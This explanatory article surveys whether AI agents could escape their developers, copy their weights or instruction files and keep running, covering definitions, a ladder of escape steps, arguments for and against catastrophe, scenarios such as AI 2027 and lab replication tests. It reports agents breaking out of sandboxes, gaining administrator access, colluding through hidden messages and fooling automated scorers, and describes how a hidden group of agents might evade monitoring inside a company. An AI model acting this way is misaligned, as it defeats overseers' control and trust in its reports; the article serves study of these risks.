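# Self-replicating AI agents escaping from AI companies: scenarios, thresholds and what would cause alarm

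## What it would mean for an AI agent to escape and copy itself

An AI agent is an AI model that takes actions on a computer over many steps, with little or no human direction. Researchers and governments have asked for some years whether such an agent could leave the control of the company that built it, copy itself onto other computers and keep running there. The full sequence remains hypothetical, but parts of it have happened. In 2026, agents got out of their developers' test environments and into other organisations' computers, and journalists began to write about AI that had "escaped".

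The idea of a machine that copies itself goes back to the late 1940s, when the mathematician John von Neumann worked out in theory how one could do it if it carried a description of its own design and copied that too. Creeper, a program the engineer Bob Thomas wrote in 1971, moved between computers on the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. In November 1988, a worm (a program that spreads across a network without anyone's help) written by the graduate student Robert Tappan Morris disrupted thousands of machines. Neither program could make or change a plan. In the "AI-box" discussions of the early 2000s, people debated whether they could contain a machine that did plan. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, played a captive AI in typed conversations and persuaded some of the volunteers acting as its guards to let it out. The evaluation group now named METR ran the first tests of "autonomous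 replication" on language models in 2023.

### Agents, weights and sandboxes

Every AI agent is built on a model, which is stored as a very long list of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and anyone with a copy of them and enough hardware can run the model. A language model by itself only turns text into more text. To make it an agent, a programmer adds software, often called a scaffold, that carries out some of the model's output as commands on a computer, returns the results to the model as new text, and repeats this until the task ends or somebody stops it.

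The model and the scaffold can run on different computers. When a programmer uses a coding agent on a laptop, the model usually runs in a distant data centre, and the scaffold on the laptop sends it text and receives text back.

Developers test and train agents in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment with limited files and tools and often no internet access. A sandbox is especially important for testing hacking skill, because the agent has to attack something and should be given a dummy target.

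Few people own machines that can run a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable models of its time. The leading companies mostly keep the size of their best models secret, but *Personality Self-Replicators* (2026), an essay by a researcher who writes as eggsyntax, gives the example of a model with 500 billion weights, which at two bytes each fills about one terabyte. That much data is easy to store, but to answer at a useful speed the chips must hold all the weights in fast memory close to the processor. Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre chip, has 80 gigabytes of such memory, so the weights alone would fill thirteen of them, and the chips would also need fast links to one another. Compressing the weights can cut the memory needed by half or more, with some loss of quality. Even so, nearly all of the world's computers would be unable to run a frontier model. An agent that took a copy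 of one would have to find a data centre to run it and pay rent there.

### What news reports call "escape"

Headlines in 2026 used the word "escaped" for events that had little in common. *"The AI Escaped" Is Four Different Stories* (Miner, 2026), written for school districts' technology offices, sorts these events into four stories, none of which involves a model stealing a copy of itself: an agent that exploited holes in its containment, a test that people had set up wrongly, a problem of trust between a coding tool and its host computer, and a controlled study with deliberately placed bait.

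Miner sorts by what failed. To judge how far an agent has got, it helps more to ask where the agent ends up, which is closer to Oliver Sourbut's approach in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (2026). Sourbut, who writes on AI risk, worried that without clear types people would misunderstand each other, overreacting to some events and dismissing others. He named four types: breaking in, breaking out, full escape and insider infiltration. The first two had already happened when he wrote in October. He called the other two hypothetical, "but perhaps nearby".

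Breaking in means getting unauthorised access to someone else's system. An agent that gets into a hospital's patient records has broken in, whether or not anyone had confined it beforehand. Human criminals do this every day. Sourbut puts the worldwide damage from cyberattacks at trillions of dollars a year, but he still considers this largely manageable because defenders keep finding and fixing weaknesses. An AI agent that breaks in is committing a familiar kind of crime, so the seriousness depends on how skilled such agents are and how many of them there are.

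In a breakout, an agent reaches systems outside its sandbox without permission, while the model keeps running on the developer's machines. The standard example is from July 2026. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how models under test got past the controls that cut them off from the internet and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. This was both a breakout and a break-in. If an agent only breaks out, the developer can still stop the model by shutting down its own machines, but it has to notice the breakout first.

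An agent can also behave badly outside its sandbox without having broken out of it. Scientific American reported on tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute in which agents did things nobody had asked for, including contacting real people with malicious files. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access, so the episode is evidence about how they behaved, but almost none about their ability to break out.

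Self-exfiltration is the step in which a model copies its own weights to machines that its developer does not control. For example, an agent doing engineering work inside an AI company might send its weights to a rented server abroad. If a spy on the staff sent the same file, that would be theft. The danger afterwards would be much the same, but we would learn something different about the AI. In either case, the result at this point is a very large file on a disk, and the copy is not yet running.

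To escape fully, an AI agent must copy its own weights off the developer's systems (self-exfiltration), and the copies must then keep themselves running outside the developer's control. In a hypothetical example, a copied model earns enough online to rent its own chips and is already running at a second hosting company when the first closes its account.

The last kind of event happens inside the company. *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments*, from Redwood Research, a group that works on keeping untrustworthy AI systems in check, defines a rogue deployment as "a deployment of your model where the safety measures are absent". This covers a thief running stolen weights and an employee who skips the monitoring out of laziness, as well as an AI acting alone. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) defines it more narrowly, as a set of agents running autonomously without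 human knowledge or permission. Under both definitions, a rogue deployment can take place within the company. Suppose an agent has a hundred hours of chip time for a training experiment and uses ten of them to run extra copies of itself that no monitor sees. The copies stay on the company's computers, and no outsider could tell that anything had happened. This case overlaps with Sourbut's insider infiltration. METR assessed it at four large AI companies and concluded that agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments in early 2026 but could not have made them highly robust.

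Whether a rogue deployment is internal or external matters most when somebody wants to end it. As Redwood Research points out, the company knows where its own data centre is and can shut it down if necessary, at great expense. It can't shut down a server it doesn't know about. Internal deployments may be harder to prevent, though. A terabyte leaving the company's network is conspicuous, and a cap on uploads might catch it, whereas an agent that works all day on the company's chips has legitimate reasons to be there.

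### Copying the weights and copying the instructions

Self-replication usually means that an AI agent starts more working copies of itself without human help. This leaves open what counts as "itself", and an agent can do it in two quite different ways.

An AI agent can copy itself by copying its model's weights, which requires moving terabytes of data and finding the chips to run them, or by copying only the files that set it apart from other agents. The second way became easy to picture in early 2026, when OpenClaw, a free and open-source framework for running agents, suddenly became popular. Each OpenClaw agent is distinguished by a handful of text files containing its instructions, a description of its personality and its notes, which *Personality Self-Replicators* estimates total about 50 kilobytes. Anyone can download the rest of the framework, and the model is typically a commercial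 one that the agent reaches over the internet. To replicate, such an agent needs only to get its text files onto another computer and have the framework start up there. In the essay's basic example, which is harmless, an owner asks her agent to set up a second copy on her own cloud account, and it does so while she sleeps.

Even if the agent's files, including its notes and history, total a megabyte, they are a millionth the size of the terabyte of weights. Over a slow home connection of ten megabits a second, the megabyte would upload in under a second and the terabyte in a little over nine days.

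But the light version leaves the model behind. It sends a request to a model on some company's servers for each step, and if the company refuses the request, the agent stops, wherever its files are and however many copies exist. This is the main reason it is easier to switch off than an agent with its own weights, which can keep running without access to a company's model. The hosting company can also stop either kind by closing the server, and banks can do so by cutting off its money, if it uses banks.

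The switch works less well than it first seems. An agent made of text files can change models about as easily as it can change its instructions, so if one company refuses to serve it, it may just move to another. It can also turn to an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download and run. A commenter on *personality self replicators* argued that model companies could not stop an agent with this fallback at all. The essay's author replied that open models were, in March 2026, still bad at long tasks, which left the few companies with good enough models in a strong position to intervene. Another commenter expected open models to match the best closed models of that spring within six to nine months. That period is now nearly over, and the best open-weight models are some months behind the leading models, so the author's reply is less reassuring now than when it was written.

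A small program on a rented server that sends requests to a language model would also be hard to notice, because thousands of ordinary businesses run programs like it. eggsyntax expects such agents to spread sooner than self-copying models, since they need much less skill, and to do less harm, closer to that of computer viruses than to a catastrophe. Unlike a virus, an agent can think about why it was caught and rewrite its own instructions before making the next copy. This could matter over time, because the versions that spread best will be the ones that people encounter.

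In the same discussion, one participant disliked the word "personality" and preferred "scaffolded system", meaning the code, memory, prompts and persona together. The author kept "personality" because the code and the model need not be copied. If an agent's files move from one company's model to another's, its memories and instructions carry over, but its abilities and much of its trained character now come from the new model. Some people would call the result a copy and others a successor, whereas it is clear what has been copied when a company loses its model's weights.

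### From breakout to survival

How close a given event comes to full escape depends on which of several separate feats the agent has managed. The AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* (2025), a set of tests for autonomous replication, divides the task into four abilities: obtaining the weights, getting them to run on new computers, obtaining money or computing power, and persistence, which means holding on to those computers and staying out of human control. With breakout added at the start, and the first run on a new machine separated from the making of further copies, there are six rungs:

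1. A breakout would show that the agent can get past one particular set of barriers, but not that it can take its weights with it.
2. Self-exfiltration would show that the developer's security had failed to protect the weights, and would leave open whether the copy could ever run.
3. Running elsewhere would show that the agent can find suitable hardware and get a model working on it, though perhaps only until the bill arrives.
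4. An agent that pays for itself would have shown that it can bring in at least what its hardware costs, which does not mean that it can multiply.
5. Making copies would show that closing one server is no longer enough, without showing that the copies could outlast an organised search.
6. Surviving attempts at removal would show that the measures people had tried so far did not work, and not that every measure would fail or that the agent could do catastrophic harm.

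An agent need not take these steps in order. One that copies only its instructions skips the second step, and so does one built on an open-weight model, since the weights are already publicly available. A human accomplice can help an agent past any of the steps, for example by paying its bills. A rogue deployment inside an AI company falls outside this sequence because it already has the weights, chips and electricity, which the company pays for, and needs only to stay hidden.

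Researchers can also test each rung separately in a simulation, so that nothing actually escapes. According to the AI Security Institute, a model that fails at some of the necessary rungs probably cannot manage the whole escape, but one that passes them all still might not. Part of the reason is that the chances of failure accumulate. An agent that succeeded at each of six rungs four times in five would get through all six only about one time in four, if the rungs were independent. The odds could be worse outside the laboratory, because real companies have defences that a simulation leaves out and people who may be looking for the intruder. They could also be better, because an agent may be able to retry a rung it fails, and other agents may be trying too.

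## The arguments that an escape could become a catastrophe, and the doubts

An AI agent could climb every rung from breakout to survival and do little harm along the way. Redwood Research uses the word "catastrophe" for an end result, such as an AI amassing power or starting a war, and does not count the escape itself. Getting from one to the other takes an argument with five premises:

1. The model has a reason to leave. It need not hate people or wish to live. Extra computing power helps with almost any task, so a model that pursues its tasks hard enough has a use for machines that nobody gave it.
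2. The model can leave, taking its weights or enough of itself to carry on.
3. It can sustain itself, which means finding hardware and keeping it without its developer's help.
4. Its copies multiply faster than people remove them.
5. The resulting population does serious harm.

METR uses the term "rogue replication" for AI systems that can get the resources they need to run independently, keep those resources and evade shutdown, which roughly covers premises 3 and 4. It treats this as one of two likely precursors of an AI takeover, along with AI that makes AI researchers more than ten times faster. The abilities that Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues tested in RepliBench fall mostly under premises 2 and 3, so premises 1 and 5 would be just as uncertain even if a model passed every test.

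### Who disputes which premise

Sceptics and pessimists both reject premise 1, for opposite reasons. Many sceptics think present models have no lasting goals and so no reason to leave. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month story of how AI might develop, describes a misaligned AI, one whose goals differ from those its developer intended. Kokotajlo and colleagues think this AI would do better to stay where it is.

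The case for premise 1 starts with how companies train agents. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* explains that companies reward agents for aggressively trying to solve problems or, more exactly, to convince people that they have solved them. An agent with this habit has an obvious use for more chips when its task is very hard.

Redwood Research doubts premise 2 because it expects fairly simple measures to stop weights from leaving a data centre. METR doubted premise 3 when it assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in late 2025. The model's time horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes, meaning it succeeded half the time at software tasks that take a skilled person that long. METR extrapolated aggressively and expected a time horizon of at most 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, and it considered even 20 hours too short for rogue replication. An escaped agent would have to keep working while police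 and fraud investigators tried to catch it, and METR had seen agents solve hour-long coding problems yet make catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine. The forecast covered only six months and ended in spring 2026, so it is weak evidence about today's models.

Premise 5 is disputed too. Redwood Research points out that causing a catastrophe takes a great deal of work, and that unless an AI is far cleverer than people, it would have to take many separate actions, any of which might give it away. Kraus (2025) makes the related point in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that intelligence is not the same as power. His article reviews *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone.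 They accept all five premises for an AI that capable.

A critic can also object that the argument needs too many premises to be true. If each of the five had an even chance of being true, and they were independent, all five would hold only about 3% of the time. In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, the blogger Scott Alexander, who helped to write *AI 2027*, says this kind of objection to the general case for AI danger is reasonable. He replies that it's hard to choose probabilities that leave less than a 5–10% chance of the worst outcome in the next decade, and that a risk of that size is worth acting on. The premises also aren't independent, since a model skilled enough to leave is more likely to be skilled enough to survive. But Alexander's reply doesn't work against someone who is confident that one particular premise is false, so examining the premises is more useful than counting them.

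### When copies multiply and when they die out

Premise 4 depends on a single number, R, which is the average number of successors per copy that survive long enough to copy themselves. The population grows if R is above one and dies out if R is below one. Epidemiologists use the same rule for infections. After n generations, N initial copies will have become about N × Rⁿ copies.

Suppose, for illustration, that each copy starts two new ones and then stops running. R is 1.2 if 60% of the new copies survive to do the same, and 0.8 if only 40% do.

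| Generation | Copies if R = 1.2 | Copies if R = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 120 | 80 |
| 5 | 249 | 33 |
| 10 | 619 | 11 |

The two populations look much alike after one generation, but after ten, one is nearly sixty times the size of the other. This also means that people who want to stop the spread don't need to find every copy. In this example, raising the share they remove from 40% to just over 50% would turn growth into decline.

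R is an average, so even when it is 1.2, the line that starts from any single copy in this example has a four-in-nine chance of dying out, if each copy survives or fails independently of the rest. A shrinking population can still do damage. With R at 0.8, the original hundred copies and all their descendants would total about 500. In reality R would not stay fixed, because defenders would learn and the copies would differ. Nobody knows what R would be for escaped AI agents, so disagreements about premise 4 are about whether it would be above or below one.

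### Outside the company or inside it

Older writing about AI takeover often has the AI escape from its data centre. This outside route requires all five premises to hold. The copies run on whatever machines they can get, and they are dangerous because there are many of them and nobody supervises them. The interviewer Dwarkesh Patel worries that such a population would be about as hard to get rid of as mosquitoes in Florida, and that it would obstruct any later attempt to slow AI development.

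Ajeya Cotra, who works on loss-of-control risks at METR, was one of three outside investigators of the July 2026 breakout at OpenAI. In an August 2026 interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ajeya Cotra*, she described a different route, in which the agents don't have to leave the company's computers. A group of agents first gets hold of a fraction of the company's computing power too small for anyone to notice it's missing. Cotra imagines 100, 1,000 or perhaps 10,000 agents that nobody is checking on, because no person started them.

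The group then waits for better models. AI companies train new ones every few weeks, and the hidden agents try to recruit each one or, if they have deeper access, influence its training so that it is loyal to them. Each new model is more capable and so better at keeping the group hidden. The company is also handing more and more of its research to AI because that is the fastest way to work. Eventually the hidden group effectively controls the company, at a time when governments and armed forces depend on the company's models.

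The group's first purpose could be trivial. The agents in the July incident were working on test tasks, many of them impossible, and put enormous effort into cheating. Cotra thinks if they had found an easy way to start more agents, they probably would have used it to get help with the cheating. A group like that could later start working to keep itself running.

She considers this route the most likely to end in a full takeover, partly because an agent inside the company is close to a huge supply of chips. An escaped copy has to find its own in what she calls "the hardscrabble world of the outside". Patel expects OpenAI and Anthropic to own most of the world's computing power from 2028, which would increase the inside group's advantage. That group also gets each new model as soon as it exists, while an escaped copy has only the weights it took.

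Ordinary work also gives a hidden group of agents cover. Thousands of agents are doing legitimate work in the company at any moment, and they make plenty of honest mistakes. If a hidden group interfered with an investigation, the staff might blame the odd results on sloppiness. Cotra's inquiry into the July incident relied heavily on an OpenAI model to read the transcripts, and she admits that her team had no good protection against that model lying.

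The objection that a catastrophe takes many actions also does not apply if an AI can influence new models. Redwood Research looked for cases in which a few actions might be enough, and the most compelling one it had heard of was an AI sabotaging the alignment of its successor.

The inside route is vulnerable because the company owns the machines and can turn them off. The group would have to stay hidden through one generation of models after another, and a report from a single new model could get it shut down. The July agents give little reason to expect such a report. In the records that Cotra's team studied, the few that considered telling a human all decided against it. But those agents hardly thought about humans at all, and when agents obtained administrator access at OpenAI on 19 July, they were so noisy that the security team noticed and quickly shut them down.

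Cotra calls this indifference to humans one of the most important mitigating facts, but a fragile one. The agents had read that an automated scorer would check their work, so they tried to fool it. The same models give relationship advice as chatbots and understand people reasonably well. She thinks that if they had read that humans would check their work, they would probably have tried as hard to fool humans.

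She thought it quite likely that agents could set up a hidden and lasting group within six months, or by about February 2027, unless security improved dramatically. She also said she lacked the expertise and the inside view of the companies to be sure they couldn't do it already. In its own report on early 2026, METR also expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust "in the coming months", as quoted in Vermes's *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior as They Become More Advanced*. Only reasoning supports the later steps, from a hidden group to control of a company.

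If models improve very quickly, the hidden group gains on the people looking for it. Slower progress gives people more chances to notice, although Cotra doesn't think a process taking twice as long would necessarily be caught.

The two routes could also be combined. Agents inside a company might get help from outside, either from copies of themselves or from publicly available models instructed to assist them.

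### Escape in the scenarios

*AI 2027* came out in April 2025. Its authors ran about 25 tabletop exercises, took comments from more than a hundred people, and say they aimed for accurate prediction. They have since stressed that 2027 was the most likely year in their forecasts, but their median dates were somewhat later.

The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain. In January 2027 its safety team finds that a model called Agent-2 might be able to "survive" and "replicate" if it got out. The team notes that this finding doesn't show whether the model would try to do so. Agent-2 leaves the company a month later because Chinese spies steal it.

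In the scenario, OpenBrain has Agent-4 by September, which is better at AI research than any human and is misaligned. It doesn't try to escape because, as long as it seems trustworthy, it will get to design its successor, Agent-5. It plans to make Agent-5 loyal to itself and not to the company.

In a footnote, the authors call escape possible but not the likeliest course, since someone would eventually notice and the cost to the AI would outweigh the gain. They then give three reasons why they might be wrong:

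- Making a successor loyal could turn out to be difficult.
- Being caught might not cost the AI much, because a company in a race could fix the copies it still had hastily and badly.
- Copies outside would be free to act fast and aggressively, with no need for human approval.

OpenBrain's staff become suspicious of Agent-4, but the evidence is circumstantial and a Chinese rival is only two months behind. In one of the story's two endings, an oversight committee votes 6–4 to keep using it. Its successor, Agent-5, wins the government's trust and takes part in a sham peace deal with its Chinese counterpart. The AI created under the deal kills nearly everyone in 2030 with biological weapons. In the other ending, the company goes back to models whose reasoning people can read, and humans remain in control.

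*AI 2027* depends on the assumption that Agent-4 can secretly work out how to give a successor the goals it chooses, a problem its makers have failed to solve. The assumption has some basis, because Agent-4 has 300,000 copies working at many times human speed, against perhaps ten human specialists. But if AIs found the problem as hard as people do, an AI in Agent-4's position could expect its successor to replace it, and would have more reason to escape.

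Early in the scenario from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, an AI called Sable escapes by getting past its safeguards, secretly stealing its own weights and running a copy that nobody monitors. It later starts a pandemic, improves itself into a true superintelligence and covers the Earth with power plants.

Sable differs from the models of 2025 in more than size. *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by AI in Context, which made a video version, lists what the book adds. Sable has lasting memory, reasons in strings of numbers instead of words, and gets cleverer the more machines it runs on at once. In one sixteen-hour run on 200,000 chips, it has over a trillion of these wordless thoughts. If each were worth one English word, a person would need about fourteen thousand years to think them all.

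These additions support the assumption the plot depends on, that ability jumps so far in one step that safeguards which worked on every earlier model fail on this one. The developer had tested its escape safeguards on older models. Sable's thinking drifts into a language of its own, and a safeguard that should raise the alarm does not. The video's makers dropped most of the additions and used many separate copies of something closer to a present-day language model. They believe a more capable version of existing technology might be dangerous enough.

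Kraus finds the behavior of the people in the story harder to accept. Sable can prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, yet its developer does no real safety testing. Intelligence agencies blame Sable's cyberattacks on human hackers, and a plague lasts for years without anyone suspecting an AI. This is even less believable after the headlines of 2026.

Other writers have imagined escapes with much milder results. *What if Agent-4 breaks out*, a post written in preparation for an alternative version of *AI 2027*, compares four escape stories, whose endings depend largely on how much computing power each author gives the AI. In one, several weak AIs leak onto the internet and behave like clever malware, and countries respond by isolating their networks. Its author assumed shortages of data and computing power, which would also keep escaped AIs from improving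 quickly. In another, the escaped AI seizes an enormous amount of computing power and wipes out humanity within a month. In a third, the escaped copies work with the original, which keeps improving at the company and so never runs short of chips.

### Would an escaped model fall behind?

An escaped copy has one fixed set of weights, while the company keeps training better models. Within months the copy would be out of date, and people could use newer AI against it. Cotra largely agrees, which is why she emphasizes the inside route. She applies the same reasoning to open-weight models, arguing that by the time they can do something like the July attack, frontier models will be doing something more alarming.

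A single escaped model is much less likely to be able to take over the world if it falls behind newer models, but it could still do harm. It keeps its skills when a better model appears, and many of the computers it might attack will still have old, weak defences. Like an agent made only of text files, an escaped agent could also switch to a newer open-weight model. This doubt therefore weakens premise 5 most in its extreme form.

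### Defenders have AI too

Kraus suggests that cheap, fast models could continuously read what more powerful AIs write and remember, and look for signs of bad intent. He adds that by the time anyone builds a superintelligence, there could be billions of highly competent AI agents, many of them working for people who don't want a single AI to take over.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that nobody would know how to keep those agents on the human side, and that the AIs might cooperate with one another and leave people out. This was mostly speculation when Kraus wrote in December 2025, but AI agents have since colluded on a large scale without anyone telling them to. Seven months later, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate and exchanged some 70,000 messages, mostly about how to cheat on their tests.

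Those agents all worked for the same company, though, and had similar training. Patel thinks that an independently built model would be more likely to report a conspiracy, and sees this as a reason to have many kinds of model. Cotra is doubtful, because the independent models would mostly be open-weight ones, too far behind to keep the best systems in check. Kraus argues that imperfect alignment may still be enough to prevent widespread collusion. Whether AI helps the defenders therefore depends on how many models they have, and on how advanced and how different those models are compared with the attacker's.

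### No lasting goal of their own

One objection is that an agent works on the task it receives and stops when the task ends. In the July incident, agents were trying to get a good score on a test, and some ended their own runs early so that others could learn something, which a machine bent on survival would be unlikely to do. People who make this objection often add that words like "want" are misleading when applied to software.

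Cotra bases her choice of words on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the intentional stance, which says it is useful to describe a system as having goals if that helps us predict what it will do. This applies to chickens and Microsoft as well as people. She also warns against carrying the comparison with humans too far. Ants want food, but they cooperate far more than humans do, so someone who expected them to want what humans want would often be wrong.

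Against the objection, a group can have a lasting aim even if none of its members does. In *AI 2027*, no single copy of Agent-4 minds being shut down, but the copies together act to preserve themselves. Something faintly similar happened in July. According to Cotra, who relied on OpenAI's account, agents running on a different model found the first group's messages days later, built on them and finished work that the earlier agents had left undone. The project outlasted the agents that began it, but its aim was to cheat on a test. The episode doesn't show that any AI has a lasting wish to live outside its company, so premise 1 remains unproven in the form that the outside route needs.

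### Ordinary security might be enough

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the broadest case against alarm in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, expect it to spread through the economy over decades, and think that people can keep control of it by familiar means, such as auditing, monitoring and giving each system only the access it needs. On this view, an escaped agent would be another security problem, and institutions that already deal with criminals and malware would adapt to it.

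The danger depends heavily on whether AI improves gradually, because defenders could then learn from small failures before they face large ones. Yudkowsky and Soares think this learning won't be enough for the first AI able to kill everyone, since nobody can safely rehearse for it. They compare this to trusting a spacecraft near Mars after testing it only on Earth. Kraus replies that they never make clear why they expect such a sharp divide between AIs that are safe to study and the first one that isn't.

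The events of July offer some evidence for both sides. OpenAI staff used ordinary security measures to shut down the agents with administrator access once their activity became conspicuous enough. But by then the first group of agents had spent most of a week passing messages that the company had never meant to allow.

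## Laboratory tests of whether models can copy themselves, and whether they try

Three of the five premises in the argument for catastrophe are mostly about ability: that a model can leave, that it can sustain itself, and that its copies can multiply. Researchers have tested parts of this in laboratories since 2023, when agents could do only the simplest of the necessary tasks. By early 2026, the best agent succeeded four times in five when told to put a working copy of a model on a weakly protected machine. Researchers know much less about whether a model would do this without instructions.

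### The first tests

In 2023, METR, then called ARC Evals, tested agents on tasks an AI would have to do to live on its own, and they completed only the easiest. Google DeepMind tested its Gemini 1.0 models for what it called "self-proliferation" in 2024, and OpenAI tested o1 and o3-mini the following winter. At the time, the companies' safety policies listed self-replication among the gravest risks.

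*Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) compares the designs of the tests run by ARC Evals, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. All three organisations split replication into separate tasks, such as gaining access to a rented computer and starting a language model on it. ARC Evals had the agent install GPT-J, and the two companies used Mistral-7B. Both are small models that anyone can download, so an agent could do well without accessing its own weights. Even so, Google DeepMind and OpenAI reported that their models managed only a few of the key tasks, mainly because they were poor at planning, solving problems and persisting.

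### RepliBench

In April 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute published RepliBench, a much broader set of tests. The institute chose the tests by adapting fault tree analysis, which engineers use to work out what must go wrong for a failure to happen. It listed what an agent would have to be able to do to replicate across the internet, then broke each ability down until the parts were small enough to test. This produced the four areas already described (obtaining weights, running them on new computers, obtaining money or computing power, and persistence), divided into 20 families of tasks. The institute counts 86 tasks, although its announcement also gives the number as 65.

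The agents worked in a sandbox that, where possible, imitated outside services such as payment firms and cloud companies. In one family of tasks, an agent must open an account with a cloud company. In another, it must set up copies of itself across a network of machines, and each copy is then tested to see whether it can do the same. Some families have easier and harder variants. For example, the model weights may be weakly or strongly protected.

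The institute tested seven frontier models and published the scores of the best five. None passed all 20 task families. The strongest, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, passed 15, or 9 if only the hardest variants count. A model passed a family if it had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. If attempts are independent, a success rate of about 7% per attempt is enough to pass. This is a sensible standard for an agent that can keep trying unnoticed, but it is far too lenient for one whose first clumsy attempt would set off an alarm.

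The models did best at tasks with a clear interface, such as renting a suitable machine from a cloud company or sending a cryptocurrency payment. They sometimes persuaded simulated people to give them money. All of them failed a simulated version of the identity check that banks run on new customers, so without a human helper they would have had trouble using the ordinary financial system. The institute expected this obstacle to weaken soon because better image generators had come out since the tests. The models also struggled to get past realistic security around the model weights and to set up copies that would last.

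Even a model that passed every family of tests might fail to complete a full escape. The chances of failure accumulate across stages, and each test starts from a clean state that the testers have prepared. In a real escape, the agent would begin each stage with whatever it had left behind in the one before, including its mistakes, and would have to remember what it had done. *SOCK* (Justin Chavarria and colleagues, 2025), which tests whether a model can make copies that persist and that work on different kinds of computer, provides evidence that this matters. Models' poor memory for earlier steps was one of the main obstacles, along with bad decisions when several agents had to work together.

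The AI Security Institute later tracked performance on 11 of the 20 task families. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, gives success rates of less than 5% for the best model of early 2023 and more than 60% for two models from summer 2025. The later models were good at the early stages, obtaining money and computing power, but still weak at getting copies to run on new machines and keeping access to those machines.

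An average score is a poor measure of whether an agent can complete a series of stages in sequence. An agent that succeeds 95% of the time at two stages and 25% of the time at two others averages 60%, but it would get through all four only about 6% of the time. The scores are also more than a year old, and models have improved a great deal since then, including at the stages where they were weak.

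### Copying on request

Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai had already tested the whole task at once. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), they told two agents to "replicate yourself" and then did not intervene. One agent ran on Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and the other on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B, both well behind the best models of the time. They chose these models because the weights were public, so a copy would not depend on a company's server.

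A trial succeeded if it ended with a separate copy running independently of the original. In ten trials each, the Llama agent succeeded five times and the Qwen agent nine. Because there were so few trials, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at about 24% to 76% for Llama and 60% to 98% for Qwen. Some failures came from basic mistakes. One agent suspected a conflict between programs and shut down the program running its own model, which ended the trial. At least once, Llama started a dummy program and treated it as if it were the copy's model.

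The task was easy in the respects that matter most for an escape. In the main trials the copy ran on the same computer as the original, although the researchers had earlier seen copying work between two machines on a local network. The agent started in a folder that held its weights and software. It had nothing to break into, and nobody was trying to stop it. BGR, a technology news site, added that the models had only followed instructions.

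Pan and colleagues nevertheless concluded that these systems had crossed a red line, and warned that self-replicating AIs could "form an AI species and collude with each other against human beings". Twenty trials of copying on request are no evidence that AIs would do this. Computer viruses have copied themselves for decades, so any red line must involve more than copying.

The result casts doubt on how the companies had tested their stronger models. The Fudan researchers thought earlier tests had failed to bring out the models' full abilities, and pointed to their own scaffold, which made the agent plan three steps ahead. Another likely reason for the different result is that their task was simpler, since it left out awkward chores such as opening an account with a real company.

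Their follow-up, published in March 2025, tested 32 models in ten trials each. This time the copy had to run in a separate container, an isolated space that behaves like another computer, though still on the same physical server. The researchers supplied the login details. They also left some necessary software off the installation list, so the agent had to notice it was missing. Eleven of the 32 models made at least one working copy, and the best did so in 70% of trials. A Qwen model with 14 billion weights, small enough to run on a good home computer, succeeded in 30%.

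Models with greater general ability tended to be better at copying themselves (success had a correlation of 0.69 with scores on a broad public benchmark). This suggests that copying requires no special skill, and that models will get better at it as they improve at ordinary computer work, whether or not anyone intends it.

### Breaking into the next machine

In both Fudan studies, the agent had permission to use the computer it copied itself to. Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, tested agents without that permission. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), the group told agents to break into another machine, copy a model onto it and start the copy. A run succeeded if the copy answered requests. The group ran more than a thousand experiments, and the table gives the results for the first machine each agent attacked.

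| Agent's model | Model it copied | Working copies, leaving out refusals | Success rate if refusals count as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 2 of 36 (6%) | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 6 of 37 (16%) | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 29 of 36 (81%) | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 47 (0%) | 0% |
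| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 85 (0%) | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 12 of 36 (33%) | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 9 of 47 (19%) | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Itself | 0 of 25 (0%) | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Itself | 4 of 31 (13%) | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 16 of 48 (33%) | 27% |

News reports mostly repeated the rise from 6% to 81% within a year. The rise is real, but the researchers had the Claude and GPT models copy Alibaba's Qwen3.5-122B rather than themselves. Their own weights stayed with Anthropic and OpenAI, out of the agents' reach. Only the Qwen models replicated in the strict sense, by copying their own weights. The equal 33% results in the table for the smaller Qwen models and GPT-5.4 are not quite comparable, because the Qwen models had smaller files to move and used a different scaffold.

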